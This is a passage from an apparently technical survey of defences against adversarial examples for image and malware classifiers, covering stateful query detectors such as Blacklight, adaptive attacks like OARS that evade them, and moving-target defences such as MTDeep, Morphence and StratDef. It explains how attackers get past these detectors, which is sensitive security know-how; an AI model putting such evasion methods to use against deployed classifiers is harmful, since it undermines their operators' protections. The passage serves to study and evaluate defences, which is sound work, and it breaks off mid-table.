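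The option to refuse inputs does help, though. The theorem also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, which refuses any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. This detector is also too slow to use, and its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. But in Tramèr's comparison of certified defences, whose figures are proven, refusal also roughly doubled the distance covered at about the same robust accuracy. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a practical certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

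The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches, whose size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed. It is of little use for malware when edits can be any size, because there is then no bound ε to halve. It also applies only to detectors that judge each input by itself, not to those that also use information from earlier inputs.

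### Comparing each query with earlier ones

An attacker who can only send queries has to send many slightly different versions of the same input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argued in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that remembering past queries gives the defender an advantage that earlier black-box defences had not used. Their detector compares each new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if they are too close to it. It does not protect against a transfer attack, where the finished adversarial example may be the only query, so Chen and colleagues combined it with a defence against transfer.

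Attackers can open many accounts, so Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with those from all users. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, Blacklight works like this:

1. Round the values to coarse steps of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Put the values in a line and slide a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
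3. Combine each segment with a secret random value and compute a hash, a number that is practically impossible to trace back to the segment.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint, and store it.
5. Refuse the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one.

An attacker who changes one colour value by enough to survive the rounding alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes and, on average, fewer than one of the 50 in the fingerprint. Two unrelated photographs have almost no fingerprint hashes in common. The defender can clear the store once a day and choose a new secret value.

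Li and colleagues ran five query attacks on four image-recognition tasks, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On CIFAR-10, detection took 2 to 28 queries on average. Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries on that dataset for four of the attacks, and 69% for the fifth. This coverage matters because an attacker can carry on after a few refusals. When every flagged query was refused, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries because it cleared its memory after each detection. Of the attackers who kept going under new accounts, 78% to 100% succeeded.

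Blacklight's designers also tried to evade it by adding noise to the queries, or by shifting, rotating and zooming the images, but it still detected every attack that reached its goal. An attacker who stopped at each refusal and resumed after the daily reset would have needed about three years. Li and colleagues thought that evasion was close to impossible in principle, because each query would have to differ from all earlier ones, while the finished example would have to resemble the original image.

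### An attack that learns from refusals

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that these two demands are compatible. An attacker can infer from a refusal that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Their attack, OARS, uses refusals to estimate how far apart queries must be, then searches for the adversarial example using only queries that are far enough apart. It still seeks a misclassified input within the size limit, but the queries leading to that input must also not trigger the detector. The attacker does not need to know in advance which detector is in use, or whether there is one.

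Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing query attacks and ran each on 100 samples, with the detectors on throughout and a limit of 100,000 queries per sample. The table covers three detectors: Blacklight; PIHA, which uses a different image hash; and IIoT-SDA, built for malware on industrial devices. Evasion rates are shares of the 100 samples. The last column gives the average number of queries per successful attempt for the best of the six attacks.

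| Detector and task | Evasion rate, unmodified attacks | Evasion rate, adaptive attacks | Queries, best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, faces | 0% | 73–100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% | 191 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% | 1,892 |
| PIHA, faces | 0–39% | 70–100% | 175 |
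| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0–91% | 30–100% | 615 |

The zeros for Blacklight confirm what Li and colleagues had measured. Random rotations and shifts, the previously known evasion method, mostly failed here too, because they also spoiled the information the attack was meant to collect. Li and colleagues wrongly concluded from the failure of such methods that no method would work.

The malware row shows that the attack can fool this detector and its classifier together, but it is weaker evidence about real malware than the other rows are about images. The experiment turns each program into a grid of numbers and limits how far each number may change, but that limit does not guarantee that the altered program still works.

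Feng and colleagues also made a first attempt at evading Blacklight on text. An attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on all 100 samples without Blacklight and on none with it. An adapted version had a 78% success rate, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which a human reader would probably notice.

### What refusal still buys

A detector that can be beaten may still be worth using if it makes attacks more expensive, though the increase is often small. One attack on CIFAR-10 that takes about 900 queries against an undefended model took about 1,500 against Blacklight. At the usual prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest increase Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for an attacker on ImageNet who saw only labels and wanted the model to give a particular wrong one. Such attackers needed around 30,000 queries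 and succeeded half the time, so hiding the scores and capping the number of queries should make a detector more useful.

The operator can also ban accounts instead of refusing single queries. Feng and colleagues tested this with Chen and colleagues' detector. The fastest attack needed two accounts on average, the next fastest three, and the slowest 21. Bans would therefore help only where accounts are hard to get, for example where they require proof of identity, and even then an attacker might need only two or three. Banning after fewer similar queries would lock out too many honest users. Li and colleagues preferred refusals partly because a user who is refused by mistake loses one answer rather than the whole account.

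Fast updating is a better argument in principle, because a defender can change a threshold or a hash function in an afternoon, while adversarial training has to be redone. Feng and colleagues tried several such updates to Blacklight on CIFAR-10. With a stricter threshold, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms more than quadrupled. With two other image hashes, one of the attacks succeeded 99% and 96% of the time. Combining Blacklight with PIHA left evasion rates between 63% and 95%. The attack adjusts to each new setting by learning from the refusals that setting produces.

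Random answers in place of refusals would hide this information, but someone who submits an unaltered image twice might then get a wrong label the second time, and would have fooled the system without changing anything. The defender also can't keep tightening the threshold. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate of a broad class of these detectors and relates them to the false positive rate.

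Later attacks have also evaded Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) introduces a query attack that needs only labels. Blacklight had a 0% detection rate on ImageNet against a version with added randomness, at the default threshold of 25 matching hashes. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that Blacklight's hashes only approximate the similarity they are meant to measure, so an attacker can craft similar queries with different fingerprints. Crafting them took far fewer trial queries than OARS.

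Lee and colleagues' detector has two stages. The first looks for similar queries using random samples of each image, and keeps the randomness secret so that an attacker cannot craft queries against it. The second checks how the model's class scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous query's score, so the scores in an attack are correlated over time. Frames from a surveillance camera can also look almost identical, but nobody chooses them this way. Because the second stage removes many false alarms, the first can use a looser definition of "similar", which makes it harder for an attacker to evade detection by spacing out queries.

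In their tests on mixed streams of harmless and hostile queries, the detection rate reached 100%, with false positives of at most 6%. They give corresponding figures of 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. They also report that the detector withstands OARS, which is the right attack to start with. But Feng and colleagues designed OARS to get past similarity checks, not to hide the correlation between scores. An attack that hid this correlation would be a harder test of the second stage.

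## The case for moving-target defence

An attacker can learn to get past a detector by seeing which inputs it refuses, but this knowledge is useful only while the detector stays the same. This applies to any model that stays fixed after training. Moving-target defence aims to make the attacker's knowledge go out of date. The defender keeps a pool of models trained for the same task and changes which one responds, or replaces the whole pool.

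### From network addresses to classifiers

Moving-target defence comes from network and software security. A computer can change its network address at intervals, so that attack traffic aimed at the old address no longer reaches it. Address space layout randomisation, a standard feature of modern operating systems, loads parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory. An exploit written for one position usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. In both cases the underlying flaw remains, but the attacker has to locate the target again.

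Colbaugh and Glass (2013), in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, applied the idea to machine learning. They designed classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, because an attacker who can't work out how the current classifier decides will struggle to exploit it. Earlier researchers had tried to make learning algorithms robust to attackers' inputs, or to predict those inputs. In two case studies from cyber defence, Colbaugh and Glass's method did better than standard static methods.

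The analogy with memory layouts is weak in one respect, because two classifiers trained for the same task tend to share mistakes, whereas an address that is right for one layout is usually wrong for another. In *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*, Martin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tried a defence that combined an ensemble of models with random changes to inputs and outputs, and found that their models were too similar. They concluded that moving-target defence against black-box attacks depends crucially on adversarial examples failing to transfer between models.

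### What a fixed model lets an attacker do

Most robustness tests start from a randomly chosen test image and let the attacker alter it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that many real attackers can also choose the image, and can send the same one again. Suppose a classifier gets a share *r* of ordinary images wrong. An attacker who submits ordinary images one at a time needs 1/*r* tries on average to find a mistake, and can then repeat it for as long as the model stays in service. Over *m* submissions, the error rate is roughly

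$$\tilde r = \frac{m-1/r}{m}.$$

If a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and the attacker can make 10,000 submissions, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries. Resubmitting that image then drives the error rate to about 99.5%, without altering any pixels. To keep the error rate under this attack down to 5%, the classifier could get only about one ordinary image in 10,000 wrong. Even then, the error rate would approach 100% as the number of submissions, *m*, grew.

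Adversarial training does not help here, and can make the attack slightly easier by lowering clean accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered images, so the attacker needs about 19 tries. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassifies 12.9%, so the attacker needs only about 8. Certified defences have the same problem, because the certificate gives no guarantee for images that the model already gets wrong.

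Randomising a model's answers is not enough either if the probabilities stay fixed. The attacker then has to find an image that the model mislabels more than half the time. This takes more queries, but the attacker can then repeat that image and keep the error rate above 50%. Goodfellow therefore recommended models that keep changing after deployment as a direction for research. He gave a toy example but did not claim to have a working defence.

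How much the argument matters depends on how easily the attacker can try many inputs. Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance can't easily turn up in fifty pairs of patterned glasses, although they might buy a copy of the system and test the glasses at home. Someone who wants a fake image to pass an automatic detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, and needs only one to get through if they would all do the same political damage.

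### MTDeep and the choice between networks

The designer of a moving-target defence must choose what the pool holds, how the system gets an answer from it, and when to replace it. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) concentrated on how the system gets an answer from the pool.

The defence uses a pool of networks with different architectures, in the hope that an attack on one will fail on the others. For handwritten digits, the pool has a convolutional network (CNN), a fully connected network, and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which processes an image as a sequence. The system draws one at random for each query, with probabilities that come from a Stackelberg game. In this game, the defender first commits to the probabilities, and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack. The attacker has watched the system long enough to work out the probabilities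 but can't see individual draws. The game is Bayesian because the defender doesn't know whether a query comes from an attacker or an ordinary user, only the probability α that it is hostile.

Two of the networks are enough to show how this works. Sengupta and colleagues built an attack on each network, using a single large gradient step, and measured the accuracy of every network under every attack. Suppose that all queries are hostile, and the defender uses the CNN with probability *p* and the HRNN otherwise. The expected accuracy, in percent, is

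$$11.63\,p + 35.72\,(1-p)$$

under the attack built on the CNN, and

$$74.65\,p + 9.65\,(1-p)$$

under the attack built on the HRNN. The attacker chooses whichever gives the lower figure. As *p* rises, accuracy falls under the CNN attack and rises under the HRNN attack, so the defender does best where the two are equal, at *p* ≈ 0.293.

| Defender's strategy | Accuracy under CNN attack | Accuracy under HRNN attack | Worst case |
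|---|---|---|---|
| Always the CNN | 11.6% | 74.7% | 11.6% |
| Always the HRNN | 35.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Each half the time | 23.7% | 42.2% | 23.7% |
| CNN 29.3%, HRNN 70.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

The best mix more than doubles the worst-case accuracy of the better network, though the system still misclassifies seven images in ten. In Sengupta and colleagues' solution for all three networks, the system uses the fully connected network 6% of the time, and accuracy rises only to about 29%.

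Mixing pays here because each network is more accurate than the other under the attack built on the other. If one network is at least as accurate under every attack, the defender should use it all the time. The strategy also collapses to a single model if one attack does the most damage to every model, because the defender can then use whichever model copes best with that attack. This is what happens to the same pair after adversarial training. A stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner then does the most damage to both networks, and the CNN has 80% accuracy under it, compared with 60% for the HRNN. An even split would reduce the worst case from 80% to 70%. Even with the fully connected network included, choosing evenly among all three gives a worst case of 76.7%, which is still below the CNN alone. (The figures for the stronger attack come from only 20 images.)

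A single model can also be the best choice when attacks are rare. Before adversarial training, the CNN classifies 99.1% of unaltered digits correctly and the HRNN 98.7%. If fewer than about 1.6% of queries are hostile, this difference outweighs the benefit of mixing, and the best strategy is to use the CNN for every query.

Within the game, the best mix can never do worse than the best single model. This guarantee covers only the attacks that the defender included. A single perturbation optimised against both networks would add another column to the table, possibly with low accuracy in every row.

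Sengupta and colleagues measure how much a pool has to gain from mixing by its differential immunity. Let *H*ᵤ be the percentage of inputs on which attack *u* fools the network it affects most, and *L*ᵤ the percentage for the network it affects least. Their formula is then equivalent to

$$\delta=\min_u\left(1-\frac{L_u}{H_u+1}\right).$$

A δ near 1 means that every attack works well on some network and badly on another. The three-network pool scores only 0.29, because the attack built on the CNN fools the CNN on 88.4% of inputs and the most resistant network on 63.6%. An attack that fooled every network on 90% of inputs would lower δ to 0.01. But δ depends only on the most and least affected networks, so one resistant network can give the pool a high score even if attacks fool all the others.

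For ImageNet, the pool held six well-known networks, and the attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to any image. The best strategy had an accuracy of 42%, compared with a worst case of 22% for the best single network. It left out two of the six networks, including VGG-16. The perturbation built on the closely related VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 73.1% of images. A larger pool is therefore not necessarily more useful. Sengupta and colleagues left open the problem of training networks with high differential immunity.

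### DeepMTD and copies made after deployment

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) criticises MTDeep as a weak form of moving-target defence because the attacker knows all of its three to six models and could look for an example that fools every one of them. The paper proposes a defence, first called fMTD and later DeepMTD, that creates new models the attacker has never seen.

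They had mass-produced devices in mind, such as driver-assistance systems. A manufacturer typically installs the same model in every car and leaves it there until the next software update. An attacker can buy one car, extract the model and spend months on adversarial examples that will work on all the others. DeepMTD lets each car make its own models:

1. When the car's computer is idle, it copies the factory model several times and adds independent random changes to the weights of each copy.
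2. It retrains the copies and puts them into service once they meet the manufacturer's accuracy requirement.
3. It runs each camera image through the copies and takes the majority label.
4. If the copies disagree by more than a set amount, it flags the image as adversarial and can ask a person to classify it.
5. It replaces the copies with new ones when it next has time to train them.

The attacker may know the factory model and the whole procedure, but not the copies in use. Song and colleagues accept that someone with physical access to the car could extract the copies too, but such a person could also sabotage the car directly.

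The alarm relies on how adversarial examples transfer between models. In Song and colleagues' tests, examples built on the factory model fooled a new model 7% to 17% of the time. When an example succeeded, the wrong label was hard to predict, even if the attacker had aimed for a particular one. Most copies should therefore agree on the right label, and the few that are fooled should disagree with the majority and often with one another.

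If each copy failed independently on 17% of adversarial examples, a majority would fail together on 7.7% of them with three copies and on 3.7% with five. Real copies share a factory model and much of their training, so their failures are probably correlated, and voting will help less than it would with independent copies. This shared origin also makes the copies practical to produce in a car, because retraining a perturbed copy can be up to four times faster than training from scratch.

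### Morphence and the expiring pool

DeepMTD replaces its models during idle time, which may not be when an attacker is making progress. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) instead replaces its pool of models after a set number of queries. Amich and Eshete argue that any finite pool eventually becomes a fixed target, because an attacker who sends enough queries can work out which model handles which inputs.

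To make a pool of *n* models, the defender starts with an accurate base model and repeats these steps *n* times:

1. Add random noise from a Laplace distribution to every weight. The noise has a mean of zero and a scale λ, which is also the average size of the change.
2. Retrain the noisy model on its own version of the training data, with the images shifted or rotated, for example. If it does not recover enough accuracy, start again with a smaller λ.
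3. For *p* of the *n* models, continue with adversarial training, using a mixture of attacks and some clean images.

The noise and the separate training data are meant to make the models differ. Larger-scale noise moves the decision boundary further, but too much leaves a model that retraining can't repair. In their main tests, Amich and Eshete used pools of ten models. Five of the ten were adversarially trained in the handwritten-digit tests, and eight or nine in the CIFAR-10 tests.

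Making the base model robust before copying it would take less training, but every copy would then inherit the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually brings. Adversarially training only some of the copies leaves the others more accurate on ordinary images. It can also make the pool more varied, because giving every copy the same adversarial training makes them more alike again.

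Morphence sends every query to all *n* models and returns the most confident model's answer. Amich and Eshete expect the ordinary models to be the most confident on clean inputs and the adversarially trained ones to do better on hostile inputs, but the rule doesn't guarantee this under attack. If nine models give the right label with 90% confidence and one gives a wrong label with 95%, Morphence returns the wrong label, whereas a majority vote would have returned the right one. Amich and Eshete rejected voting because the adversarially trained models might outvote the others on clean images. They report that Morphence is more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained model, but the comparison changes several things at once.

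The query budget *Q* can't be as small as the defender likes, because a new pool has to be ready when the old one expires. If *K* pools are in reserve, each query takes *T*_q seconds and a new pool takes *T*_n seconds to make, the requirement is

$$K\cdot Q\cdot T_q > T_n.$$

Suppose there are four pools in reserve, a query takes 0.1 seconds and training a new pool takes an hour. The budget must exceed 9,000 queries. Under constant traffic, a budget near that minimum uses up a pool every 15 minutes, about four times as fast as training one pool at a time can replace them. Once the reserve shrinks to one pool, the budget must exceed 36,000 queries. A large reserve allows rapid renewal for a while, but sustaining that pace requires faster training or training several pools at once.

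### StratDef and different types of model

A moving-target defence for malware detection can use a wider variety of models than DeepMTD and Morphence do, because other types of model perform well alongside neural networks. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) starts with decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Its candidates include undefended versions of these models and versions with other defences, including several levels of adversarial training.

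StratDef scores each candidate model for a given type of attacker and share of hostile queries. The score is the sum of three measures of how well the model classifies, minus its false positive and false negative rates. The defender can then choose the five best models, whatever their type, or the best model of each type. In Rashid and Such's tests, the more varied selection did slightly better, which fits the idea that different types of model share fewer mistakes.

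For each query, the system picks one of the selected models at random. It can set the probabilities using a game like MTDeep's, adapted for malware. An attack may evade a detector with 90% of its examples but produce only a handful, because most of its edits would have broken the program. Rashid and Such therefore multiply the evasion rate by the number of examples produced and rescale the result to between 0 and 100.

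The other strategic method ranks the models by score. The worst gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, and each model's probability of answering a query is its rank divided by the sum of all ranks. With five models, the probabilities are 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7% from best to worst. If the defender expects no attacks, the most accurate model answers every query. Otherwise, every model in the selection has some chance of answering.

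The game-based method did slightly better than ranking, but against the strongest attacker it used at most 30% of the models, and sometimes only one. Rashid and Such recognise that using few models makes a system easier for an attacker to profile, while using many means that a weak model will sometimes handle a query. Choosing evenly among all the models performed worst, as it did for MTDeep.

Rashid and Such also tested majority voting with the same selections of models. On Android malware at the highest threat level, voting reached at most 30% accuracy, while StratDef reached up to 52.6%. This shows that the method of choosing matters, but not necessarily that random variation does, because voting counts weak and strong models equally while StratDef favours the strong ones. Single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50%. The test used the same collections of adversarial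 examples that the defender had used to set StratDef's probabilities, so an attacker with unfamiliar examples might do better.

### Two kinds of movement

These moving-target defences differ in when their answers can change. In their evaluation of such defences for malware detection, Rashid and Such call a defence dynamic if the same input can get different answers from one query to the next, and hybrid if the answer stays the same until some condition is met, such as the end of a query budget.

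| System | What the pool holds | How it produces an answer | When the pool changes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | Networks with different architectures | Random draw, with probabilities from a game | No scheduled renewal | Dynamic |
| DeepMTD | Retrained copies of a perturbed factory model | Majority vote, with an alarm for disagreement | When the device has idle time | Hybrid |
| Morphence | Noisy copies, some adversarially trained | Most confident model | After a set number of queries | Hybrid |
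| StratDef | Several types of model, some with their own defences | Random draw, with probabilities from a game or a ranking | No scheduled renewal | Dynamic |

A dynamic defence makes individual answers less reliable for the attacker, but the probabilities with which it chooses each network may never change. In the two-network game, an adversarial example that fools only the HRNN succeeds on 71% of submissions. One that fools only the CNN succeeds on 29%, so an attacker who can submit it five times has an 82% chance of at least one success. A defence with unchanging probabilities is the fixed random model that Goodfellow considered inadequate. If the game's solution is to use a single network every time, the defence has no random variation either.

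Morphence, a hybrid defence, always gives the same answer to the same input between renewals, so it is in effect one large fixed classifier. An attacker can probe it without interference from randomness, and a successful example will keep working until Morphence replaces its pool of models. The example may then fail if it does not transfer to the new models. Goodfellow's argument therefore supports renewal much more directly than it supports a random draw from a permanent pool.

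An ordinary voting ensemble also has several models, but the same models vote every time, so an attacker can treat the group as a single target. DeepMTD works this way between updates, but it is a moving-target defence because each device trains its own models, keeps them secret and later replaces them.

Adding random noise to inputs also varies the answers, but it leaves the model and its decision boundary unchanged. An attacker can look for an example that works across many samples of the noise, which is how Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by random resizing and padding to zero. An attacker who knows the models in a dynamic defence can use the same approach, averaging over the models instead of the noise. The attacker can't average over a future pool of models that haven't been trained yet, but someone who knows the training procedure could train similar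 ones.

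## How much of the reported gain comes from movement

Unlike a single fixed model, Morphence has ten models, some of which have had adversarial training. The attacker has seen none of them, and the whole pool expires after a set number of queries. Only the expiry addresses Goodfellow's complaint about fixed targets. A good score under attack could come from any of the other three differences, so the overall result is weak evidence about the effect of movement until someone tests the differences separately.

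### The head-to-head test

Amich and Eshete compared Morphence with the network it copies, both undefended and after adversarial training. Each defence classified 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and Morphence used a fresh pool of ten models for every 1,000 images. There were five attacks:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single gradient step as large as the limit allows.
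- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- SPSA is a query attack. It tries many small random changes and estimates from the answers which direction raises the loss.
- The last two start with Copycat, which trains a substitute model on the target's labels, and then run FGSM or C&W on the substitute.

The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. Five of Morphence's ten models had adversarial training for MNIST, and eight for CIFAR-10.

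| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, adversarially trained | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.72 | 97.17 | 99.04 | 83.63 | 75.37 | 84.64 |
| FGSM | 9.98 | 42.38 | 71.43 | 19.98 | 36.62 | 36.44 |
| C&W | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.75 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 44.50 |
| SPSA | 29.04 | 59.43 | 97.77 | 38.96 | 59.08 | 60.85 |
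| Copycat, then FGSM | 40.33 | 72.75 | 74.06 | 16.95 | 39.26 | 39.75 |
| Copycat, then C&W | 97.04 | 98.63 | 98.82 | 51.36 | 54.72 | 58.12 |

On CIFAR-10, Morphence did no better than adversarial training against FGSM, but its accuracy on unaltered images was nine percentage points higher. The largest gains were against C&W, where adversarial training seemed to give no protection and Morphence classified almost every digit correctly.

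### What the attackers had to work with

The FGSM and C&W attacks on Morphence were transfer attacks from a closely related model, although Amich and Eshete call them white-box attacks. The attacker had the weights of the base model but not those of the ten models that Morphence used to answer queries.

The paper's appendix has no settings for C&W and no information on whether the adversarially trained network faced the same handicapped attacker, but the scores make that very unlikely. On digits, the network kept 98.63% accuracy against C&W examples made on a substitute model, but 0.0% against the supposedly white-box version. Examples made on another model would hardly do that much damage, so the white-box attack almost certainly used the network's own gradients. That attacker therefore had the weights of the network under attack, whereas the moving-target defence faced an attacker with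 the weights of a different model.

The SPSA and Copycat rows give a fairer comparison, because in both the attacker works from the target model's outputs. Under Copycat, Morphence's lead over adversarial training shrinks to 0.2 to 1.3 points on MNIST and 0.5 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10. Under SPSA, the lead is only 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 but remains large on MNIST, at 38 points.

Amich and Eshete credit this gain to movement, which they think disrupts the attacker's step-by-step search, but their experimental settings make that doubtful. They ran SPSA for ten rounds of 128 samples, which implies at least 1,280 queries for a single image, more than the pool's budget of 1,000. Yet five pools were enough for all 5,000 images, so the attacker's search queries apparently didn't count towards the budget, and the pool didn't change during each search. If so, something else hindered the search. The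 adversarially trained members probably helped, and the scores may also jump when a small change to the image makes a different model the most confident.

The size limit is another problem. In every attack, the attacker could change each value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That may be reasonable for digits, which are almost purely black and white, but on CIFAR-10 it is nearly ten times the usual 8/255. The adversarial training used an even larger limit of 0.5, enough to turn practically any photograph grey. Such images leave a network little to learn from, and this one kept only 75.37% accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained and tested at the usual limit, had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 56.1% against a single-step gradient attack. Morphence may therefore have beaten a poor example of adversarial training, and we can't tell from the CIFAR-10 results how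 it would compare with a good one.

### Taking the pool apart

Amich and Eshete also built smaller pools of four models and varied how many were adversarially trained. When none were, accuracy on MNIST under FGSM rose only from the undefended network's 9.98% to about 18%. Under C&W, it rose from 0% to about 91% on MNIST and from 1.25% to about 42% on CIFAR-10.

The difference arises because C&W examples transfer less well than FGSM examples from the base model to its retrained variants, even though C&W is the stronger attack against a known model. C&W searches for the smallest change that works, so its examples tend to lie just beyond the base model's decision boundary. Adding noise to the weights and retraining shifts that boundary slightly, which puts many of these examples back on the correct side. FGSM moves every value by the full 0.3, so its examples usually land well past the boundary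 and stay misclassified after a slight shift.

The transfer rates between copies show how alike the copies remain. The next table gives how often an example that fooled one copy also fooled another, averaged over pairs of copies without adversarial training.

| Retraining data | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, SPSA | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images for every copy | 88% | 52% | 95% | 84% |
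| Differently shifted or rotated images | 80% | 40% | 86% | 78% |

Giving each copy its own version of the training data lowered the transfer rate, but on CIFAR-10 an FGSM example that fooled one copy still fooled another six times out of seven. Adding more noise to the weights generally lowered the transfer rate further. On MNIST, the extra noise also reduced accuracy, both on clean digits and under every attack.

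So the rise to 91% shows that the copies differ from the base model, and that the attacker had the wrong model. It doesn't show that anything has to keep changing. A single retrained copy, kept secret and never replaced, might have done about as well, but Amich and Eshete didn't test one. Under FGSM, most of the gain on MNIST appears only with adversarial training, since accuracy goes from about 18% with no such members to 71.43% in the full pool with five. (The full pool is also larger, so the split is rough.)

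Adversarial training made the pools more varied. The transfer rate was lowest when two of the four models were adversarially trained for MNIST, or three of the four for CIFAR-10, and it rose again when all four were. This is decent evidence that moving-target defence and adversarial training can help each other, and it supports the decision to adversarially train only part of the pool. The best mixture depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, going from eight adversarially trained models to nine raised accuracy under FGSM from 36.44% to 38.78% but lowered it under C&W from 44.50% to 40.91%.

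### What renewal does on its own

One experiment isolates the effect of movement fairly well. Amich and Eshete ran the SPSA attack against the first pool only, then submitted the successful examples to the four later pools. All five pools follow the same recipe, so any difference comes from replacing one set of models with another. About 87% of these examples failed on the later pools for MNIST, and about 21% failed for CIFAR-10.

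The MNIST figure is impressive but rests on few examples. SPSA lowered Morphence's accuracy on digits by little more than one point, so if the first pool was typical, only about one digit in 80 gave the attacker a successful example to replay. The CIFAR-10 figure is discouraging, because 79% of the examples that fooled one pool also fooled the next. If examples fail independently, an attacker who saves two of them has a 96% chance that at least one works on the next pool.

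Renewal therefore weakens the repeat attack that Goodfellow described, strongly on digits but only slightly on photographs. The experiment doesn't cover an attacker who uses old examples as starting points for a new search, or one who is still searching when the pool expires. The results on images also don't show whether renewal works for malware, where Rashid and Such evaded several moving-target defences in independent tests.

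### Why several weak defences can share a weakness

Morphence already combines movement with adversarial training, and adding a detector would combine all three kinds of defence. Such additions help only if the parts fail on different inputs. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three combinations of fixed defences against a white-box attacker who knew every component.

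The first combination, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two should complement each other. The second combines a general classifier with specialists that each cover only some of the classes, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. The third combines three detectors from separate research groups and rejects an input if any of them flags it.

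To attack the three detectors together, He and colleagues took the highest of their outputs,

$$D(x)=\max_j D_j(x),$$

and treated it as the output of a single detector. An input that gets past *D* gets past all three, so Carlini and Wagner's trick of merging a detector with the classifier works without further changes. The table gives the average change the attack needed, as an L2 distance.

| Combination | Dataset | Without a defence | Against the combination |
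|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| General classifier plus specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations do force larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 these were still too small to see. Most of the benefit of feature squeezing came from one component. Reducing the colour levels alone required a change of 3.86 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-10, so on CIFAR-10 the attack on the full combination actually got by with less. (These distances come from a search, so a better search could lower any of them.)

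The three detectors also failed on many of the same examples. The density test was fooled by 96% of the examples made to fool the detector that uses the image, and by 92% of those made to fool the detector that uses the network's inner layers. Examples made to fool the density test fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Adding the density test to either of the others therefore helps little, even though it works on a different principle.

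*ATHENA* (2020) argues, more hopefully, that two or three weak defences are too few, but that many diverse ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. Each model in its ensemble trains on images transformed in a different way, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their answers. The results from He and colleagues don't rule this out, because two of their combinations had only two or three parts. But their transfer figures give a reason to measure how often the models fail together before relying on having many of them.

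### Adding a detector to Morphence

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) uses a detector to fix a fault in the original Morphence, which relies on its hardened models being the most confident on hostile inputs. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, ordinary models handled nearly all the hostile images instead, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The adversarially trained network did slightly better, at 14.47%.

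Morphence-2.0 chooses the group of models first:

1. A separate network, trained without labels, turns the image into a list of features.
2. The detector measures how far these features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image goes to the adversarially trained models. Otherwise it goes to the ordinary ones.
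4. The most confident model within the chosen group answers.

After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, but it is somewhat less likely to be correct. The defender sets the threshold using harmless images, for example at the distance that 95% of them stay below. The CIFAR-10 results below show the percentage of correct answers for pools of ten models, nine of them hardened.

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Morphence | Morphence-2.0, 95% threshold | Morphence-2.0, 90% threshold |
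|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.37 | 82.65 | 83.34 | 79.44 |
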